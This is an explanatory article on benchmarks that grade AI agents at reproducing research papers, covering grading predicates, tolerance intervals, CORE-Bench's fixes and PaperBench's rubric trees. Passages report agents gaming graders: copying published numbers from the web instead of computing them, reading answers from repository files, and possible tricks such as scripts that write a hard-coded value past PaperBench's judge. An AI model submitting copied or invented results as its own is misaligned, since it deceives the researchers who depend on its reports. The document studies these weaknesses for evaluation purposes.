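# Paper-reproduction benchmarks for AI research agents: how reproduction is turned into pass-or-fail checks, and who can verify the grade

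## What it means to reproduce a paper, and how that becomes a pass-or-fail check

A paper-reproduction benchmark is a set of published research papers with a procedure for grading an AI agent's attempts to obtain their results again. An agent here is a large language model that works towards a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line. It installs software, writes and runs code, reads the error messages and decides what to try next. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This excludes a chatbot that a person steers prompt by prompt.

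Most of the papers in these benchmarks report computational experiments, often in machine learning, so an agent with a terminal and enough processors can in principle repeat the whole experiment. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which describes one of the newest of these benchmarks, argues for testing agents this way because reproduction is difficult and because the field gains directly when somebody does it. Scoring is awkward because a scientist who tries to reproduce a colleague's result ends with a judgement, often a hedged one, whereas a benchmark has to score hundreds or thousands of attempts by a rule that a program or another language model can apply.

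### Reruns and reimplementations

Reproducing a paper means obtaining its reported result again. Anyone with the authors' code can do a rerun, which means executing that code. Without the code, they have to do a reimplementation, which means rebuilding the method from the paper's text. Some cases fall in between, such as when the authors release their code but no trained model, and whoever reruns the code has to train the model before measuring anything.

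Researchers have never agreed on the terms for reproducing a result. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "reproducibility" when an independent group obtains the result with the authors' own artifacts and "replicability" when the group develops everything itself. (An artifact is anything released with a result that helps others check it, such as code, data or trained model weights.) ACM swapped the two words in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*), so its older badges use them the other way round. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers on the subject and found eight different topics under the same few terms. Many researchers, including PaperBench's creators, use "replication" for a reimplementation. The word "reproduction" covers both reusing the original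 artifacts and reimplementing the work.

A successful rerun shows that the authors' program still produces the reported number. The rerun can succeed even if the program does something other than what the paper describes or scores well because of a bug. A successful reimplementation shows that the paper's text contains enough detail to get the result. When a reimplementation fails, the cause is hard to identify, because the result may be wrong, the authors may have left out a detail, or the person rebuilding the method may have made a mistake.

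### How often people succeed

Later researchers tend to quote a 63.5% success rate for reimplementation, which comes from one person's records. Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, tried to implement 255 papers from scratch, the oldest from 1984. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, excluded papers whose code he had seen before succeeding and papers whose authors he knew well. He reproduced 162 of the 255.

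His definition of success involves a lot of judgement. He required his own code to confirm at least 75% of a paper's claims. When the authors claimed an enormous speed-up, he accepted one of the same order of magnitude, such as 300 times faster instead of 700. When they claimed to beat other methods, he wanted at least 90% of the new method's rankings to agree with theirs. He compared raw numbers only as a last resort, and accepted anything within 10% of the reported value, or better. He compared results without a number, such as the quality of generated images, by eye.

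Readability was the strongest predictor of success, and papers that gave their settings in full were also reproduced more often. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, his later account of the study in The Gradient, Raff adds that he emailed 50 authors with questions. He reproduced the papers of 22 of the 26 who answered, but only one of the 24 who did not. This may be partly because authors with weak results were less likely to answer, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that papers also leave out much of what a reproducer needs.

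Raff regards his 63.5% success rate as a lower bound, since specialists might have succeeded where he failed (he could not reproduce a single Bayesian paper). Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, think it is probably too high, because he chose papers close to a software library he was writing and got better with practice. The point about practice looks weak, because the year he first attempted a paper had no significant relation to success in his data.

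Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited AI papers, spending at most 40 working hours on each. They succeeded at least in part with six of the seven papers that had shared code and data, and with five of the fifteen that had shared only data. "At least in part" is a generous standard, since one agreeing experiment could meet it, and the team finished every experiment for only three papers. These results don't really conflict with Raff's finding that papers with released code were no easier to reproduce, because he never used the code. His data show only that authors who release code do not write noticeably more reproducible papers.

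### From a judgement to a condition

Raff and Gundersen's team could look at an odd case and make up their minds. A benchmark needs a checkable predicate, meaning a condition that is true or false of an attempt and that a fixed procedure can test. A simple one for reproduction has three parts, and an attempt passes if all of them hold:

- |reproduced value − reported value| ≤ tolerance;
- both values refer to the same metric, the same data split and the same configuration;
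- a recorded run produced the reproduced value.

The tolerance is how far the new number may be from the target and still pass. The data split divides the data into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final measurement. The configuration is the rest of the set-up, such as the model, its settings and how the data is cleaned.

A tolerance of zero would be too strict because machine-learning programs make random choices, such as how to shuffle the data and which weights to start training from. A second run can repeat those choices if it uses the same seed, the number from which the program generates them. But identical seeds can still give different results on different platforms or library versions, according to *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch. One reason is that computers round as they add, so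 summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented accuracy of 0.91. Suppose a paper on classifying images reports that accuracy and little else, and that the tolerance is 0.01. The table applies only the numerical part of the predicate to six attempts.

| Condition | What the authors did | What the agent does | Agent's value | Numerical test |
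|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data split | scored the validation set | scores the test set | 0.88 | fail |
| Metric | counted every image equally | averages the accuracies of the classes | 0.86 | fail |
| Preprocessing | dropped unreadable images | keeps them | 0.89 | fail |
| Seed | reported the best of five runs | runs once | 0.89 | fail |
| Method | trained their new method | trains an older method by mistake | 0.905 | pass |
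| Source of the value | measured it | copies it from the paper | 0.91 | pass |

The check fails the first four agents, whose work was sound, and passes the last two, whose work was not. A wider tolerance would pass some of the sound attempts, but also more bad ones. Raff's fallback tolerance of 10% would accept any score from about 0.82 upwards. If 85% of the images showed the same kind of object, a program that always named that object would score 0.85 and count as a reproduction.

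In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine language models 20 times each on 30 competition mathematics problems, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points. Moving the same model between computing clusters shifted accuracy by up to 8 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so a single run can fall within one point of the original score only if it gets the same number of problems right. Among the papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce, four did not describe the data split, and the team reproduced none of them. Four others left out the seeds, and the team reproduced all of them at least partly. The samples are tiny, but the difference makes sense because the team judged whether the conclusions agreed, and a conclusion can hold even when a new seed changes the exact number.

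Requiring that a recorded run produced the value guards against an agent that copies the value instead of computing it. To check this, a grader needs an execution trace (the recorded commands, logs and outputs of a run) and can look there for where the value appeared. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code but only 38% with seeds or traces. Requiring that like be compared with like means setting the terms of the comparison before the agent starts. Salunkhe and colleagues do this by fixing the configuration, the metric, the reported value, the data used to measure it, and the score that counts as success.

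### The repository runs, the output matches, the rubric passes

Ding and colleagues find three checkable predicates at work across the reproduction benchmarks: the repository runs, the output matches, the rubric passes.

"The repository runs" means that the agent got the released code to execute from start to finish. This can be difficult because research code often depends on old library versions and undocumented steps. But a program can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. SUPER, a benchmark in which the agent sets up a research repository on a clean machine and runs a designated experiment, therefore also compares the outputs with expected results.

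Checking that "the output matches" means applying the numerical test above, with more or fewer of its conditions enforced. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reruns, giving the agent a paper's code and data and asking it questions about the results. The best agents have nearly solved this kind of task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the benchmark's hardest level.

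"The rubric passes" suits attempts that no single number can sum up. A rubric is a written list or tree of requirements, for example that the agent's code computes a certain quantity as the paper describes it. PaperBench, whose agents reimplement 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code, uses rubrics that its builders developed with those authors. When there are thousands of requirements, an LLM judge, a large language model that reads the evidence, usually decides whether each one is met. This procedure is only loosely fixed, because the model can reach different verdicts on the same code, whereas subtracting two numbers always gives the same answer.

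### Why a bug fix is easier to check

Benchmarks for coding agents solved a similar grading problem earlier and more cleanly. *SWE-bench* (2023), the best-known of them, started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. It kept only those that resolved a reported issue and came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. That left 2,294 tasks. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the agent's patch goes into a container with a fixed snapshot of the project, where it must pass every test for the bug and every older test that already passed.

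Ding and colleagues attribute the strength of this arrangement to three properties that reproduction lacks. First, people wrote the test before the agent began, and it returns a yes or no. Second, the task comes with the exact code, library versions and command, so the test checks the same thing on every machine. Third, the test is meant to catch patches that look right but are wrong. A paper reports a number in a table, and whoever checks it has to recreate the conditions that produced it, some of which come from earlier papers it cites. Nothing in the paper rules out a wrong method that happens to produce a similar number, as when the agent in the table trained the older method and scored 0.905.

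Ding and colleagues overrate software tests on the last of these properties. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, rarely with other people's wrong answers in mind. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks, and applied them to 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. In one task, the original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches that could not handle any other kind passed. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that roughly 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, and others checked too little of the requested feature.

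Yu's team could repair a faulty software test by adding the missing cases and running them on patches that agents had submitted long before. Tightening the check on a reproduction can be harder, because a benchmark's designers need facts about the original experiment. If the authors never recorded their data split or which images they excluded, the designers can only write to them, as Raff did, and may not get a reply.

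## SUPER and CORE-Bench: running released code and matching its output

In 2024, most AI agents could not get research code to run. *SUPER* (Bogin and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, was an early benchmark for that skill. It uses code from papers on language processing and avoids well-known repositories. Its median repository had 14 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site where users star projects they like, compared with 12,557 for the projects in SWE-bench. Code with few users tends to have sparse instructions and no one to keep it working with newer libraries.

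Bogin's team wrote the Expert set, 45 tasks that each require the agent to run one experiment and report its metrics. They hired programmers experienced in such experiments, who each solved a task in a notebook and submitted the answer, the exact code version and the library versions. Whenever a programmer had to settle something the task left open, such as a training setting with no default, the team added that choice to the task so that two agents working correctly should get the same number. The agent never sees the notebook. A program compares each value in the agent's answer with the programmer's value, accepts a difference of up to 0.01, and scores the task by the share of values that match. This tolerance is a hundred times stricter for an accuracy reported on a scale of 0 to 100 than for one reported between 0 and 1.

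The targets come from the programmers' runs and often don't appear in the paper. To keep each task under ten minutes on a machine without a GPU, the team chose small models and added instructions such as loading only the first ten examples of a dataset. Where they could, they substituted a dataset or model that the repository's instructions don't cover. A pass therefore means the agent got the repository to do what a competent programmer got it to do, whether or not the paper's results were right.

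An agent that installs everything correctly but trains with one wrong setting can score zero, the same as an agent that fails at the first command. To tell them apart, the team picked two to six "landmarks" from each notebook. These are pieces of output that appear once a step has run, such as a message that training has finished. The landmark score is the share of these that appear in the agent's own output. This score is generous because a program prints the same message after training with the wrong settings. The team also made 152 smaller tasks, the Masked set, by deleting part of a programmer's solution (such as the lines that fix a library conflict) and leaving the agent to fill the gap.

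A language model wrote a further 604 tasks from the repositories' instructions, and these had no solutions to compare with. The check was only whether the named script ran for a minimum time without an error. Bogin and colleagues tested this check on the Masked tasks, which did have solutions. It agreed with the landmark score in 90% of cases but with the correctness of the answer in only 69%. Some scripts failed the check because they crashed while drawing a final figure, after producing the right answer. Others passed because they ran past the minimum time, but broke later.

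The best agent at the time, running on GPT-4o, scored 16.3% on the Expert set and 46.1% on the Masked set. Agents did best when an error message showed what was wrong. They solved 73% of the tasks that involved making code run without a graphics processor, but only 27% of those that involved loading a new dataset, where they tended to guess a function's arguments without reading the code. These scores are out of date, but *AstaBench* (2025), a later suite of tests for science agents, includes the Expert set and the hardest level of CORE-Bench.

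### Capsules from Code Ocean

CORE-Bench appeared in the same month as SUPER. Siegel and colleagues wanted it to cover about a hundred papers from computer science, medicine and social science, but confirming that a single paper reproduces can take a few hours. To save time, they used Code Ocean, a website where researchers publish their work as "capsules". Each capsule bundles the code, the data and a description of the software environment, so that a visitor can rerun everything with a click.

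The CORE-Bench team chose 90 of 5,090 capsules, half for developing agents and half for testing them. Each capsule had to belong to a public paper, use Python or R, run on the team's own machines, finish within 45 minutes, start with a fairly simple command, label its outputs clearly and give nearly the same result each time. The team wrote one to eight questions about each capsule's output, such as the test accuracy of a neural network or the correlation between two quantities in a plot. An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and every task has at least one question that the team thought impossible to guess.

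The same questions appear at three levels of difficulty. At the Easy level, the agent receives the finished output and only has to find the answers in it. At the Medium level, it receives instructions and a Dockerfile, a file that specifies how to build the software environment. At the Hard level, it has only the code's README file, so it has to install the libraries, work out the right command, run it and read the results. The first agents, again with GPT-4o, solved 60% of the Easy tasks, 58% of the Medium ones and 21% of the Hard ones. Most of the trouble at the Hard level came from clashing library versions.

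The reference answers come from the builders' reruns of the capsules, not from the papers, so an agent that reports what the code produces would pass even if a table in the paper contained a typo.

### Three runs and an interval

Siegel and colleagues reran each capsule three times by hand and used the three results to decide how far an agent's answer could stray. They accepted an answer inside the 95% prediction interval, a range calculated so that, if results scatter in a bell curve, the next run will land inside it 95 times in 100. Their paper cites a statistical source for the method and prints no formula, but the code that Nadgir and colleagues gave to people reproducing papers in a later study spells it out:

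mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is their standard deviation (with n − 1 in the denominator), and t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from few runs. For three runs, t is 4.303, so the margin on each side is 4.97 times s.

Suppose the three runs gave accuracies of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. The mean is 0.91 and s is 0.01, so the interval is about 0.86 to 0.96. This is much wider than the two-point range of the runs because three runs are little evidence of how much a fourth might differ. With five runs and the same s, the margin would shrink from 0.050 to 0.030.

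The method fails when results are very noisy, so the builders rejected capsules with high variance. One rejected capsule returned a probability of 0.42 on its first run and 0.78 on its second. Applying the formula to those two runs gives an interval from about −3.4 to 4.6, which contains every possible probability.

The interval also breaks down when answers don't vary from run to run, which is the case for all but 17 of the 181 questions. If three runs all give 0.4929241, then s is zero and the interval shrinks to that single point, so an agent that reports 0.493 fails. One capsule on drug sensitivity prints 0.4929241 in a figure's title and 0.493 in its legend, so an agent can do all the work correctly and still fail by copying the number from the legend. A rerun on another machine can also differ in the last decimal places, which is enough to fail.

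### From 42% to 95%

For a year after CORE-Bench's publication, progress looked slow. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which describes the CORE-Bench team's public leaderboard, lists Hard-level scores of 33% for GPT-4.1 and 27% for the newer GPT-5. These came from CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions). CORE-Agent's highest score was 51%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.5 scored 42% when Anthropic released it in November 2025.

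*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 note by Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's builders, reports that the same model scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists the Claude Code run as costing $87, compared with more than $150 for each CORE-Agent run that scored 42%.

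Carlini also found problems with nine tasks. In eight, the grader penalised tiny floating-point differences in deterministic results, or the question had more than one valid reading. Kapoor's team checked Opus 4.5's answers to these eight by hand and marked them correct. They removed the ninth task because its code downloads data from a web address that no longer works. These changes raised the score to 95%, with two failures in the remaining 44 tasks, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

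Kapoor explains that nobody had noticed earlier because, when the best agents scored around 20%, few of them got far enough to give a right answer in a form that the grader rejected. Every regraded answer changed from a failure to a pass, but a benchmark can also pass answers that it should fail.

Other maintainers of the benchmark had been working on the same flaw. The UK government's collection of AI evaluations includes a version of CORE-Bench whose grader strips stray punctuation and, since December 2025, rounds the agent's answer to the precision of the reference. This helps an agent that reports 0.4929241 when the reference is 0.493, but not one that reports 0.493 when the reference is 0.4929241.

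### What the logs showed

Nadgir and colleagues reviewed the Hard tasks using the agents' logs, covering passes as well as failures. They used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches logs for behaviour the user describes, and then manually reviewed every failed task and everything the tool flagged. Of the 45 tasks, 15 contained errors and 20 offered a shortcut. Four had both, so 14 tasks had neither.

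| Problem | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the reference is the lowest |
| Unclear question | 3 | The question asks for the best accuracy on "a test dataset" without saying which |
| Grading too strict | 7 | A file gives the unrounded accuracy and a figure the rounded one, and only one counts |
| Unsolvable task | 4 | The data is no longer online |
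| Shortcut | 20 | The answer is already in a file that came with the code |

In most shortcut tasks, the agent could find the answer, or something close to it, in files already in the repository. One question asked how many counter-arguments the original researchers had offered in a dispute over their study, and an agent could count the matching rows in a data file without running any of the paper's code. Another asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. Python's main plotting library makes the first line blue by default, so an agent could read the plotting code and guess. Siegel's team had tried to rule out guessing by asking questions with open-ended answers, but that doesn't help when the answer is already in a file.

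Nadgir's team did not count it as a shortcut when an agent calculated the correct answer by running only the code it needed or by writing a small script of its own, and they left those tasks unchanged. This is sensible, because a busy scientist would do the same, but it means that a pass does not guarantee that the full pipeline ran.

The logs also led the team to recheck a task in which all three manual runs had given the same answer. Several agents had failed it with no visible mistake, and when the team ran the code twice more, the answer changed. Three matching runs are weak evidence that an answer is stable, because an answer that differs in one run out of five will still match across three runs about half the time. In another task, the answer differed between the Python 3.6 of the original runs and Python 3.12 with newer libraries. Agents at the Hard level choose their own versions,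 so they could fail such a task even with a working modern set-up.

The team dropped 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten, for a total of 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1. They also loosened the grader, which now allows for floating-point error at the edges of the interval, accepts an unrounded answer when the reference is rounded, and accepts several answers where the output supports more than one. They warn that reading logs can miss problems, because somebody has to describe a behaviour before the tool can search for it, and some problems show up only in particular runs.

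### How much of the score belongs to the scaffold

Correcting the benchmark didn't lower the scores. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next four agents missed one each. A second set, CORE-Bench OOD (out of distribution), has 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Nadgir and colleagues ran 12 agents on it, all in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold. Two solved every task, and the weakest solved 16 (84%). Both sets are too small to rank the top agents, but strong agents handle capsules from unfamiliar fields about as well as the original ones.

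Changing the scaffold affected accuracy more than most changes of model did. The table shows accuracy on the 39 tasks, with the model makers' own scaffolds (Claude Code for Opus, Codex CLI for GPT) in one column and the open-source OpenCode in another. Reasoning settings differ slightly between the columns.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Maker's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
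| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% | 85% |

GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between scaffolds is as large as the gap between a mediocre agent and a nearly perfect one. CORE-Agent also produced the only perfect score, so it is not simply a bad scaffold. GPT-5.4 failed some tasks with CORE-Agent but solved each of them with at least one other scaffold. Kapoor offered two guesses about why Opus 4.5 made a similar jump. Anthropic may have tuned the model to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. Updating a scaffold can also change scores, as GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one.

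GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent often gave up on the code and tried something else. In one task, where broken file links had left the data folder empty, it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one of them. It failed only because it picked the number for a different experiment. The grader checks the value but not where it came from, so it could have marked the task correct if GPT-5.4 had submitted the right number.

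The second difference is between repairing the authors' code and rewriting it. When an agent hit an obstacle and made a targeted repair, it succeeded 95% of the time. When it discarded the code and wrote its own, it succeeded 68% of the time. The gap was almost the same (96% against 68%) among the 26 capsules where agents had tried both, so it probably doesn't just reflect harder tasks prompting more rewrites. The benchmark counts a successful rewrite as a rerun, although it is really a small reimplementation.

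An agent's confidence in its own work doesn't help in deciding which reproductions to check. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked them afterwards how confident they were. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and none was clearly better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. Their confidence dropped as the number of failed commands rose, but failed commands had no relation to whether the final answer was right.

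### Leaving out the papers that fail

Siegel and colleagues deliberately left irreproducible papers out of CORE-Bench, arguing that they weren't needed to measure whether an agent can run a paper's code. Because every task has an answer, a failure must come from the agent or the grader. Including broken papers would require someone to establish that each one really was broken, which takes far more work than rerunning a good one.

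The drawback is that the score covers only half of what a reproducer does. A scientist who reruns a colleague's code must also be able to conclude that it doesn't give the reported result. On CORE-Bench this is never the right conclusion, so an agent that invents or copies a number whenever the code fails loses no points for it. Nadgir's team removed four unsolvable tasks that had been included by mistake. That was right for a test of running code, but those were the only tasks where an honest agent should have reported failure.

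CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results can be reproduced, so it doesn't test whether an agent recognizes a failed reproduction. Such failures are common. Siegel's team looked at the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers try to reproduce published work, and found that only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data were fully reproducible. An agent that reran 95% of working papers correctly and reported success on everything would score 95% on a benchmark like CORE-Bench, but it would be wrong about more than a third of those 28 papers.

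*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a selection bias and contrasts CORE-Bench with REPRO-Bench, where the agent rates how far a paper's findings reproduce.

The selection also favours tidy code. The benchmark *ReproBridge* (November 2026) gives an idea of how much tidiness helps. It has 1,029 tasks from 36 machine-learning papers, each with five human-verified reference scores, and a separate auditing program checks the evidence that the agent ran the experiment. Four models succeeded on 76.4% of tasks on average when they started from the authors' raw code. They succeeded on 92.6% when given a cleaned-up version of the code, a ready-made environment, launch scripts and a guide. Much of the difficulty of a rerun therefore lies in recovering steps that the authors knew but didn't write down. The 76.4% also suggests that agents have not solved reruns in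 general, even though they have solved CORE-Bench.

Nadgir and colleagues came closer to ordinary conditions in a small randomized experiment with people. They chose ten award-winning machine learning papers and ten social science papers, without requiring that anyone had confirmed the results. An earlier check had failed to reproduce two of the social science papers perfectly. Five members of the team made 50 attempts, half with an agent (GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI) and half with no generative AI, and stopped after three hours if they had no result. Both the papers each person attempted and whether they used the agent were assigned at random.

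To compare times, the team fitted a model of the logarithm of each session's length that accounted for some papers and people being slower than others. Working alone took an estimated 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The true factor is probably larger, because five of the 25 solo sessions hit the time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it needed no help beyond being started.

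Sessions with an agent were faster but not clearly more accurate. With an agent, 18 of 25 sessions matched the published number, compared with 15 of 25 without one. Five of the ten solo failures happened only because time ran out. Among sessions that finished, the failure rate was about the same, at 28% with an agent and 25% without. Both rates are far higher than the 7% on CORE-Bench. The comparison is rough, because the target in this experiment was the number in the paper, which is the kind of target people usually care about, while the target in CORE-Bench was the output of the code.

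The experiment also shows that one failed attempt is weak evidence that a paper's result can't be reproduced. There were only two of the 20 papers whose result nobody matched. At most three people tried each paper, so those two account for at most six of the 17 failed sessions. The other failed sessions, at least 11, were on papers whose result someone else in the study matched.

Here the prediction interval was used in the opposite direction from CORE-Bench. If the first run missed the published number, the participant ran the code twice more and counted a match if the published number fell within the prediction interval of their own three runs. Participants whose runs varied more got a wider interval, and so passed more easily. Three of the 18 successes with an agent and four of the 15 without one were counted this way.

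Caution is warranted because the study had only five participants, who were also co-authors and knew when they had an agent. The papers still had to have available data and take under 45 minutes to run. In one attempt, the agent worked out that training all 40 models would take more than ten days, so it and the researcher agreed to evaluate trained models released by the paper's authors instead. That tests less of the paper than retraining the models would have.

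### Hiding part of the code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) introduces AutoExperiment, a benchmark whose tasks fall between rerunning released code and reimplementing a paper. Its builders start from papers that volunteers had already reproduced in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, and they run the original code to confirm that it gives the published results. They then replace the contents of one or more functions that carry the core of the method with a line that stops the program with an error. The agent gets the paper, the rest of the code and the command that runs the experiment, and it has to write the missing code. With nothing removed, the task would be a rerun, and each further missing function moves it closer to the full reimplementation that PaperBench requires.

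SUPER's Masked tasks also hide code, but mostly the code the hired programmer wrote to get the repository running. In AutoExperiment, the agent has to rebuild part of the science. A failure there is easier to interpret than in a full reimplementation, because people have already shown that the complete code gives the result and that the paper's text is enough to rebuild the hidden code. A wrong number therefore most likely comes from the function the agent wrote.

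## PaperBench: a weighted tree of requirements

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests whether AI agents can fully reimplement 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). All 20 were spotlight or oral presentations (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025).

The team used a language model to screen out unsuitable papers, such as those that were purely theoretical or whose experiments needed several linked machines, a closed model like GPT-4 or new data from human volunteers. They then wrote to authors whose papers were suitable until 20 had agreed to help, which took 42 requests. This probably made the set easier to reproduce than a random selection, since Raff had far more success reproducing papers whose authors answered him.

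### One attempt

One of the 20 papers, *What Will My Model Forget?*, is about predicting which examples a language model will start getting wrong after someone updates it to fix other mistakes. An agent assigned this paper starts in a software container with one graphics processor and internet access. It receives the paper, a page of instructions, an addendum and login keys for online services. The keys come with $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, because some of the papers' experiments use them. The rules set no time limit, but OpenAI gave agents 12 hours in its own tests.

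In the addendum, the authors supply details they left out of the paper and mark parts that the agent can ignore. Without it, many failures would come from gaps in the paper and would reveal little about the agent. But a success with the addendum doesn't show that an outside scientist, who wouldn't have it, could rebuild the method from the published text.

The agent can browse the web but must avoid the sites on each paper's blacklist, which includes the authors' repository and any other reproduction online. After a run, a program searches the agent's logs for the blacklisted addresses, and a person checks any matches. The team found that 10 of its 646 runs had used blacklisted material and set their scores to zero. This search would miss a copy of the code on an unlisted site.

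The agent never sees the rubric, so it has to work out from the paper which experiments matter most. It submits a folder of code with a script called reproduce.sh at the top level, which should run every experiment from beginning to end.

### The fresh machine

Before grading, the evaluators copy the agent's folder to a new virtual machine with the same type of graphics processor and run reproduce.sh there for up to 12 hours. The script produces a log and any result files the agent's programs write.

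PaperBench includes this second run because the agent has spent hours with a paper that contains the right answers. The agent could type the paper's numbers into a results table, either to cheat or as a placeholder it forgot to replace, and nobody could tell from the finished folder whether a program had computed them. The LLM judge therefore considers only result files that the second run created or changed. A table the agent typed in earlier keeps its old modification time, so the judge never sees it. The second run also exposes honest mistakes, such as a program that works only because the agent installed a library by hand and left that step out of the script.

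PaperBench therefore checks that a recorded run produced the value, which CORE-Bench does not, but the check can be fooled. If reproduce.sh starts a program that writes "0.91" to a file, that file is new and passes the check on modification times. When the judge decides whether a result matches, it sees the script, the log and the new output files, but not the source code, where the trick would be obvious. The submission would still lose points elsewhere, because the judge reads the source code when it checks whether the agent implemented the method. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes, and they suggest that others test the judge with submissions designed to fool it.

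### Three types of leaf

The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top requirement is that the whole paper has been reproduced. It splits into the paper's main contributions, which split again into smaller requirements. The team kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves, the requirements at the ends of the branches. One leaf, for a reinforcement learning paper, specifies how the agent's network should sort reward values into 32 bins.

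Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors then corrected and approved it. Each leaf has one of three types, which determines what evidence the judge sees. The judge always sees the documentation and reproduce.sh.

| Leaf type | What must be true | Number of leaves | Source code | Log of the fresh run | New result files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement a step correctly | 3,674 | yes | no | no |
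| Execution | The step ran during the fresh run | 4,076 | yes | yes | no |
| Result match | The outputs show a particular finding | 566 | no | yes | yes |

In the paper on forgetting, one code leaf requires a program that generates a certain model's predictions on a certain dataset and scores them as the paper describes. An execution leaf requires the agent to test one of the forecasting methods on every combination of model and dataset in one of the paper's tables. The corresponding result leaf requires the scores to show that removing one term from the method makes it worse in every combination. An agent can pass this last requirement without matching any of the paper's numbers, because it concerns only the direction of a difference. This avoids the problems with seeds and narrow tolerances, but a language model then has to judge whether the evidence meets a requirement written as a sentence.

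A submission without a reproduce.sh script scores zero on every execution and result leaf, however good its code is.

The number of leaves varies widely between papers. *Challenges in Training PINNs*, a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,963, of which 1,815 are execution leaves, probably because it compares so many training set-ups. *Stochastic Interpolants with Data-Dependent Couplings* has only 69. Each paper counts equally in the final average, so a typical leaf in the shorter rubric affects the benchmark score about 28 times as much as one in the longer rubric. Starace and colleagues argue that the thousands of leaves make up for having only 20 papers, but this seems too generous because leaves from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. For example, an agent that can't load a dataset will fail every leaf that needs it.

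### How the score adds up

The judge gives each leaf a 1 or a 0. Every other requirement gets the weighted mean of the requirements directly below it:

score of parent = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is each child's score and w is its weight. The rubric's writers set each weight by hand, based on the requirement's importance relative to its siblings, regardless of difficulty. Repeating the calculation up the tree gives the paper's score at the top.

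Suppose a paper has a main contribution with weight 2 and a secondary one with weight 1. Each contribution has a code leaf and an execution leaf, both with weight 1, and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent passes everything except the main contribution's result.

| Contribution | Code (weight 1) | Execution (weight 1) | Result (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (weight 2) | pass | pass | fail | (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50% |
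| Secondary (weight 1) | pass | pass | pass | (1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 100% |

The paper's score is (2 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / 3, or 67%, although the agent did not reproduce the main result.

Another agent could reproduce the main contribution completely, never start on the secondary one, and also score 67%, because (2 × 100% + 1 × 0%) / 3 = 67%. Most scientists would value the second attempt far more. The tie also depends on the weights. If each result leaf had a weight of 6, the first agent's score would drop to 50% and the second agent's would stay at 67%. Starace and colleagues accept that other rubrics for the same papers would have been just as valid, so a small difference between two agents may come from the rubric writers' choice of weights.

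### Partial credit

The best reason for partial credit is that it distinguishes between agents that fail to reproduce a whole paper. If an agent had to pass every leaf to earn a point for a paper, every model that OpenAI tested in 2025 would almost certainly have scored zero, and a model that had written most of the method would have scored the same as one that gave up after ten minutes. Human reproducers give partial credit too. Both Raff and Gundersen's team counted papers that they had reproduced only in part.

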